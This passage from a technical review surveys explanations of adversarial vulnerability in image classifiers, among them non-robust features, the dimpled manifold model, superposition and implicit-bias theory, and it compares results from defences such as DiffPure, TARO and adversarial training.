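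A variant that adds a learned model of adversarial perturbations kept 87.50 percent accuracy in the stricter test. It kept 90.10 percent against smooth perturbations designed to defeat diffusion purifiers, though on a sample of only 64 images. Those perturbations reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to zero. The variant needs adversarial examples for training, so its 16-point advantage in the stricter test doesn't come from the data manifold alone.

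| Defence, CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 | Earlier or weaker test, percent | Stronger test, percent | Who ran the stronger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 46 | 9 | Athalye and colleagues |
| DiffPure | 70.64 | 46.84 | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 | Lee and Kim |
| TARO, two noise levels | 88.27 | 71.09 | Wesego and Rooshenas |
| TARO with a model of perturbations | 86.91 | 87.50 | Wesego and Rooshenas |
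| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 46 | 47 | Athalye and colleagues |

### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training does not require a model of the manifold. But most of the perturbed images it uses lie off the manifold, so its success is also consistent with the off-manifold account. Generative models still help by supplying additional training images, and Nie and colleagues note that diffusion models work best for this.

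The highest CIFAR-10 result in Bunzel's 2026 survey, 75.28 percent, comes from MeanSparse, which Amini and colleagues introduced in 2024. It suppresses small variations in the activations of an adversarially trained network. On ImageNet at 4/255, MeanSparse reached 62.12 percent, well above DiffPure's original 40.93 to 44.39 percent.

On CIFAR-10, the best TARO variant beats these networks, but the version that relies only on a diffusion model does not. The comparison is uneven because RobustBench tests fixed networks on thousands of images, while the stricter TARO test ran a defence with random steps on 128. Sampling error alone can't explain a 12-point lead, but a stronger attack could still remove it, as happened to DiffPure's lead.

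Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) produced the network behind the 75.28 percent. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, they measured how robustness grows with network size, the amount of training data and the quality of synthetic images. Their best network reached about 74 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a record at the time. They extrapolated these trends and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90 percent, and that getting much closer to this limit by scaling alone would be impractical. From a small test with people, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images also levels off near 90 percent, because some changes within the 8/255 limit make a small photograph no longer look like its original class.

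## Predictive features, dimples and superposition as competing explanations

The results on purification suggest that many errors lie off the manifold but don't explain why training leaves them there. Researchers have proposed that perturbations exploit patterns that predict the class, that training leaves the decision boundary almost flat against the data manifold, and that networks store more features than they have neurons. These explanations disagree most about whether a perturbation contains information about the class it makes the classifier predict.

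### Features that predict the class but that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. The feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0.

A feature is robustly useful if the average of y · f(x) stays positive when an attacker chooses, for every image, the allowed perturbation that lowers y · f(x) the most. A useful, non-robust feature has a positive average on unperturbed images but not under this attack. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so it does not favor ears and tails over a pattern that people cannot see.

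For example, suppose the classes differ along two directions. Along the first, their means are +1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1, so the sign gives the right class 84 percent of the time. Along the second, the means are +0.01 and −0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the sign is right 98 percent of the time, but moving an image by 0.02 typically reverses the sign. A classifier trained only for accuracy should rely heavily on the second direction.

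Ilyas and colleagues analysed a general version of this example, with two normally distributed classes. They proved that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two measures of distance. The attacker is limited by the L2 length of the perturbation, while the classifier measures distance in each direction relative to how much the data vary in it. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the variance is the same in every direction, whereas natural images hardly vary in most directions. Adversarial training makes the classifier act as if the data varied more in these low-variance directions, by the same formula that Xiao and colleagues later applied to on-manifold attacks.

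### Training on images that look mislabelled

To test whether real perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. For each training image, they chose a target class and added a small perturbation (L2 length at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10) that made an ordinary network assign the image to that class. They then labeled the image with the target class, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

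In one version they chose the target class at random, and in the other they based it on the original class, for instance by always using the next class on the list. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10. The table gives percent accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training images | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Reduced ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
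|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3 | 87.9 | 62.0 |
| Perturbed, fixed target | 43.7 | 64.4 | 33.4 |

Random guessing gives 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, a network that learned only the visible content would do worse, because it would always associate that content with the wrong class. The new network must therefore have learned something from the perturbations that also helps classify ordinary photographs.

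In a discussion of this result in the online journal Distill, Goh's *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) showed that faint traces of visible features can account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88 percent accuracy in the version with random targets. Random labels are uncorrelated with the visible content, so a perturbation that makes an image very slightly more cat-like can create a small correlation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, answered that the version with fixed targets rules this out. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, so all robust features in that version still point to the wrong class.

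Eric Wallace suggested in the same discussion that the new network copies the old one, much as a student model can learn from another model's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying is compatible with their hypothesis. If the perturbations changed only features that are useless on natural images, the copy would be useless on natural images too.

### Datasets with and without non-robust features

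Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they took another image at random and changed its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the training image in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. They then gave the changed image the training image's label. The resulting robust dataset should contain mainly features that the adversarially trained network uses. As a control, they used an ordinary network to build a non-robust dataset in the same way. Its images look like the random starting images, so their labels seem wrong.

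They then trained networks on both datasets without any attacks. The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Crawford and colleagues measured when they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | Attack at 3/255 | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 94.1 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 81.5 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 84.5 | 42.2 | 2.0 |
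| Adversarial, original images | 87.8 | 83.2 | 61.6 |

Changing only the data made a network noticeably more robust to weak attacks, so the training procedure can't be the sole cause of vulnerability. But this robustness almost disappears at a perturbation size of 8/255. To find out why, Crawford and colleagues used the network trained on the robust dataset to build another dataset. Its images again looked like the starting images rather than the target class, so that network had evidently found non-robust features in images that were supposed to contain very few.

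### Perturbations with nothing to learn from

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others. His attack pushes the chosen network towards the wrong class while pushing ten networks of the same design, trained from different starting weights, towards the correct one. He then repeated the experiment with fixed targets, giving each image the label of the next class. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last two columns show results for a new network trained only on the perturbed and relabelled images.

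| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Unaltered images assigned to the correct class | Unaltered images assigned to the next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6 | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |

With Nakkiran's perturbations, the new network learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels and gained nothing from the perturbations. Adversarial examples therefore don't need to contain predictive features. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never claimed otherwise. They saw the result as further evidence that perturbations containing predictive features transfer between networks. In their own earlier comparison of five network designs, those that learned better from the mislabelled images were fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

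They also argued that networks trained with fixed targets rely more on the hidden features than on the visible ones, but this depends on the perturbation. In Nakkiran's experiment with PGD and an L2 limit of 2.5, networks relied more on the hidden features (33.2 versus 27.3 percent), but at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 they relied more on the visible ones (40.4 versus 23.7 percent).

Nakkiran also created adversarial vulnerability in a problem that has no fragile features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10 percent of the images are mislabeled. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9 per pixel on a scale from −1 to 1. A ResNet18 was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted 99.9 percent of the 10,000 training images, including the mislabeled ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel made it fail on almost every test image.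 Tanay and Griffin demonstrated the same overfitting in linear classifiers.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common such bugs are in ordinary PGD attacks. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and recorded how much a perturbation changed the copies' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between unaltered images of the two classes. A ratio near 1 means the copies respond as if the image's class had changed, and a ratio near 0 means the perturbation exploits a flaw specific to the attacked network.

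| PGD limit on CIFAR-10 | Successful perturbations with a ratio below 0.1, ordinary training | Same, with sharpness-aware minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Bugs are common among very small perturbations but almost absent at the usual limit of 8/255. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its own weights, removes many of the bugs but doesn't make the shared features more robust. The perturbations needed to change these features had an average L2 length of 0.38 with or without it, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Bugs and fragile shared features therefore seem to be at least partly separate weaknesses.

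This measure tests whether networks of the same design share a weakness. It doesn't show that the weakness comes from a pattern in natural images, because networks could share the shape of their decision boundaries for some other reason.

### A boundary that clings to the manifold

Shamir and colleagues explain adversarial examples by how the decision boundary moves during training. In their dimpled manifold model, they picture all images on a horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with clusters of cats and guacamoles scattered over it. They argue that the boundary first "clings" to the sheet, moving towards it until it lies almost flat against it, instead of forming vertical walls between the clusters as one might expect. The boundary then develops shallow dimples that take it just below the cats and just above the guacamoles. The network labels everything above the boundary "cat" and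 everything below it "guacamole".

Their argument that the boundary clings to the sheet is informal. Suppose the boundary starts well above the sheet, so the network labels every image "guacamole". The misclassified cats pull the boundary down, while the guacamoles have little effect because they are already on the correct side. If the boundary starts below the sheet, the guacamoles pull it up in the same way. Once the boundary is close, shallow dimples are enough to classify the images if the network's score changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet. The boundary then bends less than it would if it had to form walls around every cluster.

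They observed both phases in a small network that learned to label points on a line in a plane and on a sheet in three dimensions. Nobody can draw the boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier, so they tracked its average distance from the test images during a ResNet-50's training. The distance fell rapidly in the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated. This fits the model, but a boundary could also come close to every image without lying parallel to the manifold, as in Zhang and colleagues' example with narrow dips.

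If the model is right, the shortest path to an error is a tiny step at right angles to the sheet. Real guacamole images lie far away along the sheet, so the step contains little that looks green or mushy. It can spread over thousands of pixels and change each by a small positive or negative amount, so it looks like noise.

Adversarial training deepens the dimples because the perturbed images lie farther from the sheet and the boundary has to pass beyond them. Deeper dimples need sharper bends, which makes training harder and may reduce accuracy on unaltered images. Shamir and colleagues contrast this with Ilyas and colleagues' view that adversarial training makes a network learn different features. In the dimpled model, the boundary keeps nearly the same overall shape, but the shortest path to it now runs partly along the sheet. This would explain why perturbations that fool adversarially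 trained networks often resemble the target class. Training with random noise should also deepen the dimples, which fits the curve-drawing experiment of Kindermans and Staats.

### Measurements on and off the manifold

To test the model on real images, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold with an autoencoder. They slightly changed each number in an image's compressed code to get a set of on-manifold directions at that image. They then split PGD perturbations into a part along these directions and a part perpendicular to them, and also ran attacks restricted to one part or the other.

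| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient dimension | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimension of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of a perturbation relative to its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| Same ratio for random perturbations | 7 | 4.89 | 6.48 |
| Effect of the on-manifold part on the network's scores | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| L2 length needed, unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
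| L2 length needed, off-manifold attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| L2 length needed, on-manifold attack | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |

On-manifold attacks needed perturbations about four to six times as long as unrestricted ones (3.6 times on MNIST, 6.2 on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet), while off-manifold attacks needed hardly any extra length. However, a result by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard implies similar factors, of about 7, 4.9 and 6.5, for random subspaces of the same dimensions. The perturbations were slightly closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random ones on CIFAR-10, but further from perpendicular than random ones on MNIST and ImageNet.

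The measurements therefore confirm that most of an adversarial perturbation lies off the manifold, but they don't show that training made the decision boundary parallel to the manifold. An attack on any nearly linear classifier whose weights have no special relation to the manifold would produce similar measurements.

The autoencoders' reconstruction errors are also larger than the perturbations. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.88. The separately reported mean squared error implies a distance of only about 0.55, but even this is larger than the average perturbation, 0.3. Still, the on-manifold directions capture meaningful changes that a random subspace wouldn't. The on-manifold part of one perturbation opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2, and that of another turned the grass under an aeroplane blue, as if the aeroplane were a ship at sea.

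### The mislabelled images seen as geometry

Shamir and colleagues explain the experiment with mislabelled images without appealing to predictive features. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the guacamoles. The attack moves every cat down by 2ε and every guacamole up by 2ε, so the first network now labels the cats "guacamole" and the guacamoles "cat". The second network is trained on these images with these labels, so its "guacamole" examples are at height −2ε and its "cat" examples are at height +2ε. If its boundary settles at a distance ε from each image, it passes through heights −ε and +ε, just as the first network's boundary did. The second network then classifies unaltered cats and guacamoles correctly, even though nothing about the perturbations was cat-like.

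But a flat boundary at height 0 would also fit the second network's training images, and with twice the margin. The unaltered images would lie on this boundary, so their classification would be arbitrary. The explanation therefore works only if the second boundary settles closer to its training images than it has to. Shamir and colleagues expect clinging to cause this, but they support the reinterpretation with a schematic drawing, not an experiment.

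The version with random targets is harder to explain with the model. If attacks move images up or down at random, each part of the sheet has training images on both sides, and under the model there is no reason for the new boundary to bend the right way around unaltered images. Yet Ilyas and colleagues measured higher accuracy with random targets than with fixed ones. Leaked robust features may explain some of the difference.

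A related objection is that the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature is vacuous. Nakkiran, who calls it that, points out that one can turn any robust feature into a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. In the earlier tilting example, the first coordinate determines the class and all others are zero, but the classifier gives the others some weight. Its score meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though it is useful only because of the robust first coordinate.

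Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition allows this but argue that their experiments rule it out. An attack on such a classifier changes mainly the coordinates that are zero in the data. After relabelling, the first coordinate points to the wrong class in every training image. A linear classifier trained on these images would never do better than guessing on unaltered ones, where only the first coordinate is nonzero. Real networks trained this way do much better than guessing, so the perturbations must change something that varies among natural images. This is a strong argument against a flat boundary, but it may not apply to a dimpled one.

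Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary and suggest that non-robust features correspond to the off-manifold dimensions. This is possible only if the manifold is curved. A useful feature has to differ between natural images, and on a flat manifold their off-manifold coordinates are all the same. Suppose instead that the images lie on a circle, with cats on the upper half and dogs on the lower half. At the top of the circle, the vertical direction leaves the manifold, but height still distinguishes cats from dogs. For tiny perturbations to fool a classifier this way, the manifold only needs slight ripples that are related to the class.

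### More features than neurons

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial vulnerability in how networks store features. Researchers often assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with n neurons has room for only n perpendicular directions, but it can store many more features if their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition. This works because most features are absent from most images, so the overlaps rarely matter.

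When one feature is active, every feature that overlaps with it also seems slightly active. The network can learn to ignore small false signals, but an attacker can make many of them add up. Suppose 100 features share 20 neurons as evenly as possible, so that any two directions overlap by about 0.2. A random disturbance of length 0.5 in the other 99 features typically shifts the reading of a given feature by 0.1. A disturbance of the same length, chosen so that the false signals add up, shifts it by 1 while changing each of the other features by about 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues described how small changes to many pixels add up in the same way.

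Gorton and Lewis tested this idea in toy models that compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature was present from always to a tenth of the time. Rarer features led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Elhage and colleagues had suggested this link in 2022, and with their attack the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

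Gorton and Lewis then trained toy models adversarially, which reduced superposition. Overlaps between features were on average about twice as large in an ordinary model as in a robust one. So in toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. However, they controlled superposition by changing the data, and a model that stores more features also gives an attacker more features to disturb. Attacks on the toy models also increase reconstruction error rather than cause wrong labels, because these models only reconstruct their inputs.

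In real networks the evidence is weaker because nobody can directly measure superposition or control it. The measure used in toy models is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. It works there because the models use the same weights to compress and rebuild their input, which fixes the weights' scale. In many classifiers, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next would change the measure without changing any answer.

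Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations by combining a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They applied them to ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, some with ordinary training and some with adversarial training against perturbations of L2 norm up to 1, 3 or 5. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. But if adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, as Ilyas and colleagues propose, the error could fall simply because there are fewer features to reconstruct.

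They also counted the dictionary entries that each image activated. In the last stage of the network, unaltered images activated 126 entries on average, and images attacked with PGD activated 351. This increase fits the idea that attacks combine many unrelated features, but the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues raised the average only to 128. An unusual image might also activate more entries for reasons other than overlap between features.

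Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and possibly the main one. Their toy models support the claim that superposition causes vulnerability. Their ResNet18 experiments changed only robustness, so they show at most that robustness affects superposition.

### Predictions that could separate the accounts

All three accounts predict that adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the network loses useful features (predictive features), has to bend its boundary more sharply (dimples) or has less room to store features (superposition). They also all predict small perturbations that look like noise, so neither fact helps to choose between them. They make different predictions about what another network can learn from a perturbation.

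If perturbations change predictive features, a new network should be able to learn from them how to classify natural images, and perturbations that contain more of these features should transfer better. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues and by Nakkiran confirm both predictions for standard attacks. The dimpled model has been less successful at explaining transfer, which Shamir and colleagues call their main open problem. They hope that the manifold's shape, which all networks trained on the same kind of images share, will help explain it.

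The superposition account holds that perturbations activate features whose directions overlap with those of the target class's features, but which may otherwise have nothing to do with that class. If so, perturbations should transfer only between networks with similar overlaps. Gorton and Lewis explain the mislabelled-image result by saying that the interfering features come from circuits that are useful in themselves, but they didn't test this. A proper test of the superposition account would change the overlaps in a real network without changing its training data or features.

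Researchers also haven't tested whether the off-manifold part of a perturbation contains information about the class. Nakkiran illustrates his attack with a drawing in which the on-manifold part of the gradient contains features of the target class and the off-manifold part is random. Shamir and colleagues, by contrast, interpret the mislabelled images as teaching the second network through the off-manifold part alone. Nakkiran's experiment doesn't show which view is right, because he selected perturbations by their effect on other networks and never measured their direction relative to a manifold.

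One could repeat the mislabelled-image experiment on data with an exactly known manifold, such as the drawn curves of Kindermans and Staats, and keep only the off-manifold part of each perturbation. A new network trained on these images should learn nothing useful if Nakkiran's drawing is right, but should classify unaltered images well, at least with fixed targets, if the dimpled model is right. Good accuracy would also be compatible with predictive features, but only if the unaltered images differed by class along the perturbation directions, which one could check directly.

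## What training does in directions the data do not cover

### Weights that never change

The training data did not determine the off-axis weights in the linear example. Melamed and colleagues worked out what training does with such weights in networks with one hidden layer.

Their network computes the score

N(x) = u₁ · max(0, w₁·x) + … + u_m · max(0, w_m·x)

and chooses the class by its sign. Each of the m hidden neurons has D trainable weights w, one per pixel value, and a fixed output weight u of 1/√m or −1/√m. A neuron is active for an image if w·x is positive, and otherwise it contributes nothing. All training images lie in a flat d-dimensional subspace.

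Gradient descent changes w only by adding multiples of training images, so every change lies in the subspace. The part of w perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random starting value however long training lasts. If the starting weights have the standard variance of 1/D, this part has a squared length of about g/D, which is 0.99 for CIFAR-10 if d is 30.

These leftover weights have no effect on any image in the subspace, but they respond to perturbations that leave it. Melamed and colleagues proved that a perpendicular perturbation can change the class of an image x, and that the necessary L2 length is at most

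8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/a) · √(D/g),

where a is the number of active neurons whose output weights favour the other class. Training effectively stops once the score reaches the order of (log D)², because the loss is then almost flat. An image whose values are of order 1 has a length of about √D, so the perturbation becomes small relative to the image as D grows.

For images the size of CIFAR-10's, the guarantee is weak. If a is a quarter of m, the bound is 45 times the score, while an image with values of order 1 has a length of about 55. The proof also requires g to be at least 32(m − 1) · ln(m²D), which allows at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues regard this as a limitation of their technique. The network's slope suggests that much shorter perturbations would work. With half of the neurons active, the score changes by at least 0.5 per unit of length in the steepest perpendicular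 direction. If the slope stayed the same, a perturbation with a length of twice the score would be enough.

The factor √(D/g) hardly depends on the intrinsic dimension d of photographs. For CIFAR-10, raising d from 30 to 300 increases the factor by 5 percent. By this account, a network is vulnerable when a sizable fraction of directions point out of the subspace, and increasing that fraction further makes little difference.

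A single perturbation direction fools the network on every image. This direction is a signed sum of the weights left over from the network's random initialization, so a network initialized differently would have a different direction. These leftover weights therefore can't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks.

Making the leftover weights smaller reduces the vulnerability. Melamed and colleagues proved that if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1/(√2 · D) instead of 1/√D, which is 78 times smaller for CIFAR-10, the slope off the subspace is at most 1/√D. A perturbation then has to be about as long as the image to fool the classifier. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, has the same effect more slowly. With step size η and penalty strength λ, each training step multiplies the leftover weights by 1 − ηλ. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, shrinking them 78-fold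 takes about 87,000 steps.

Experiments with smaller starting weights used three-layer networks trained on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions and on random points on a sphere. The smaller weights increased the perturbation length needed for attacks off the data subspace and for unrestricted attacks, while attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected.

Photographs do not fit into such a small flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 directions account for 90 percent of the variance in CIFAR-10 and 216 for 95 percent. The images still vary a little in the remaining directions, so the weights there receive a gradient. On a curved manifold, the perpendicular directions change from image to image, so a direction perpendicular to the manifold at one image may be covered by other images. Melamed and colleagues leave this case as an open problem.

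### Why a maximum margin can be fragile

The influence of the starting weights fades if training continues for long enough, because the leftover parts stay the same size while the trained parts keep growing. What then matters is the implicit bias of training, its tendency to favour some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Lyu and Li, and also Ji and Telgarsky, proved a general result about this for a class of networks that includes those with one hidden layer. Once such a network classifies all training images correctly, further training turns its weights towards a solution of the conditions for a maximum margin:

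minimise the sum of all squared weights, subject to yᵢ · N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image,

where the labels yᵢ are +1 or −1. For a linear classifier, this gives the boundary farthest from the training images, which is also the most robust one. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that a network with a hidden layer can behave very differently.

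An example with 100 clusters of images, 50 in each class, shows why. Suppose the cluster centres are perpendicular to each other and have length √D, with D = 3,072. A classifier that picks the nearest centre has its boundary at a distance of √(D/2), or 39, from every centre. A network with a separate neuron for each cluster could come close to this distance. But two neurons are enough to classify all the centres correctly, if one adds up the 50 positive centres and the other adds up the 50 negative ones. The sum of squared weights is then only about a seventh of what it is with 100 separate neurons, so a preference for small weights favours sharing. But the two shared neurons together respond to all 100 centres, so a perturbation of length √(D/100), or 5.5, can change the label by moving an image slightly away from every centre of its own class and towards every centre of the other.

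Vardi and colleagues proved this kind of result for n nearly perpendicular training images. Fooling some networks on these images takes perturbations of order √D, but gradient training leads to a network that perturbations of order √(D/n) can fool. The proof requires fewer training images than dimensions, though in experiments the same perturbation also fooled the network on almost all images in larger sets.

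Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed this restriction by assuming k clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. With at least k · (ln D)² training images, the trained network classifies new images correctly with high probability. There exists a network that withstands perturbations of length √D/8, but the trained one fails at a length of order √(D/k)/c, where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters. The number of neurons makes no difference. The perturbation is a sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. Because it depends only on the data, it fools every network that training might produce, so this mechanism predicts that adversarial perturbations transfer between networks, while leftover weights do not.

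The argument also works without a dimension gap, because the clusters in this model spread out in all D directions. But the predicted perturbations are long, about 1/(c√k) of the length of the images, ignoring constant factors. The theorem applies to fewer than D/10 clusters, or about 300 at CIFAR-10's size. With 300 clusters and classes of equal size, the formula gives 12 percent of an image's length. By comparison, the perturbations that Shamir and colleagues needed on CIFAR-10 had an average length of 0.30, around 1 percent of the length of a typical image.

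### Clusters on shifted sheets

Haldar and colleagues added a dimension gap to the cluster model. An image from cluster r is

M·x + ζ_r + ω.

Here x is a list of d numbers, the sum of a cluster centre of length √d and a small individual variation. The matrix M places x in D-dimensional space without changing distances. The shift ζ_r is the same for all images in a cluster, and each of its D coordinates is random with variance τ². The last term, ω, is noise of length at most 1. Apart from the noise, each cluster lies on its own flat d-dimensional sheet. The sheets are parallel, and the shifts separate them slightly.

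Haldar and colleagues split each neuron's weights into a part along the sheets, which they call authentic weights, and a part perpendicular to them, which they call volatile biases. At the maximum margin, a neuron's weights are a weighted sum of the training images, so the perpendicular part is a weighted sum of the perpendicular parts of ζ and ω, with no x term. On clean images, this part acts much like an extra bias for each cluster, but an attacker can change the neuron's output by moving an image along it.

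They proved that the trained network classifies new images correctly with high probability and gave upper bounds on the size of perturbations that fool it. The table omits constant factors, and its last column assumes that τ² = d/D and that D is much larger than d.

| Perturbation | Measure | Bound | With τ² = d/D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | L2 | d / (c√(kgτ²)) | √(d/k) / c |
| On-manifold | L2 | √(d / (k(2 + τ²))) / c | √(d/(2k)) / c |
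| Off-manifold | L-infinity | d√(2 ln 2g) / (cgτ) | √(2d · ln(2D) / D) / c |
| On-manifold | L-infinity | (√d + τ√(2 ln 2d)) / (c(2 + τ²)) | √d / (2c) |

The two L2 bounds are of the same order, and neither shrinks as D grows. Their assumptions limit τ² to the order of d/D, so τ can't stay fixed while the first bound falls as 1/√g. Smaller shifts make off-manifold attacks harder. For example, with τ² = 1/D, the off-manifold L2 bound is d/(c√k), which is larger by a factor of √d.

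Only the off-manifold L-infinity bound goes to zero, roughly as √(log D / D), and it does so entirely because perturbations are measured in L-infinity instead of L2. When D rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the L-infinity size of a fixed L2 length spread evenly over all D values falls by a factor of 10, and the bound falls by a factor of 8.

The on-manifold L-infinity bound stays constant because the proof uses the full length of each cluster centre as an upper bound on its largest coordinate. This upper bound is accurate only if M concentrates the signal in a few pixels. When Haldar and colleagues ran simulations with a random M, which spreads the signal over all coordinates, the L-infinity size of on-manifold attacks also went to zero. The contrast in the table therefore reflects how the signal is spread over the pixels, and the theorem doesn't show that off-manifold directions are more dangerous.

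The theorem's assumptions also require a very high intrinsic dimension, d. With only two clusters, they can hold only if d is above a million, far more than any estimate for photographs. The theorem is therefore best read as a description of how the quantities scale.

### Directions that carry label information

The off-manifold attack in the theorem moves an image along the sum of the shifts ζ, each multiplied by its cluster's label. Every image in a cluster has the same shift, which identifies the cluster and therefore its class. If τ² is d/D, the shifts are about as long as the cluster centres in x and just as useful for classification. The shifts are predictive features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, even though they are perpendicular to the sheets.

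Without shifts, the maximum-margin network's only perpendicular weights come from noise, and the off-manifold bound becomes infinite, so the theorem gives no information about directions in which the data are constant. The only weights in those directions are left over from the start of training. Haldar and colleagues therefore argue that the vulnerability found by Melamed and colleagues would disappear if training converged, though they concede that it matters in practice because training is always finite.

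A perturbation along the leftover weights is random with respect to the class and specific to one network, whereas one along the shifts contains label information that another network could learn, and it should fool other networks trained on the same data. Many real perturbations transfer between networks, so leftover weights can't be the whole explanation, but they could account for some of the network-specific flaws that Crawford and colleagues found among very small perturbations.

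### Simulations, grey borders and higher resolution

Haldar and colleagues tested their theorem on 1,000 artificial data points with d = 100 and increasing D, using a network with 2,000 hidden neurons. They measured how strong an attack had to be to reduce accuracy to 10 percent. As D grew, the L2 length of the off-manifold perturbation needed followed the trend in the theorem, and a smaller share of each unrestricted perturbation lay along the manifold. That share would also shrink for a random perturbation, because d/D falls. Reducing the starting weights by a factor of a hundred, or using weight decay, made the networks only slightly more robust. This suggests that leftover weights were not the main cause of the vulnerability in this experiment, which is expected when the shifts carry label information.

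Another experiment added a grey border to MNIST digits. A border of P pixels on each side adds 4P² + 112P pixels to the image (the paper misprints this as 4P² + 2P), so a 3-pixel border raises the number of pixels, D, from 784 to 1,156. Distances between digits stay the same, and so does the intrinsic dimension. As the border widened, the length of the L2 perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network fell and then levelled off. The network also became less robust to L-infinity attacks, and so did networks trained on Fashion-MNIST with borders.

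Adding a border doesn't change how robust a classifier can be. A classifier that crops it off is as robust as one trained on the original digits, because cropping can't lengthen a perturbation. The loss of robustness must therefore come from what training does with the extra pixels. The theorem of Haldar and colleagues doesn't apply to the border, which is the same in every image and so contains no class-specific shift. Weights left over from initialization are a more natural explanation, although a convolutional network also applies filters learned from the digits to the border. Repeating the experiment with much smaller starting weights would help distinguish these causes.

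Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks to distinguish photographs of dogs from photographs of churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. All reached about 99 percent accuracy, but those trained at higher resolution were more vulnerable to L-infinity attacks of up to 16/255. Estimates of d hardly changed with resolution, so the gap between d and D grew almost exactly as much as D. The experiment therefore can't separate an effect of the gap from an effect of the number of inputs. The 2026 study of photographs at four resolutions found the same trend, but the way loss gradients scale with input size could produce it without any effect of the manifold.

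Haldar and colleagues also suggest that adversarial training works by closing the dimension gap. The perturbed images fill a region with all D dimensions, so off-manifold attacks should disappear. Covering so many dimensions would also explain why adversarial training needs more data. But closing the gap doesn't guarantee robustness, since the clusters of Frei and colleagues have no gap and networks trained on them are still fragile.

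### Directions that training learns slowly

Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, point out that reducing dimensions, for instance with PCA, does not make networks robust in practice, as it should if surplus dimensions cause the errors. They propose that the vulnerability comes from directions in which the data vary only slightly, and they extend the term "off-manifold" to these directions.

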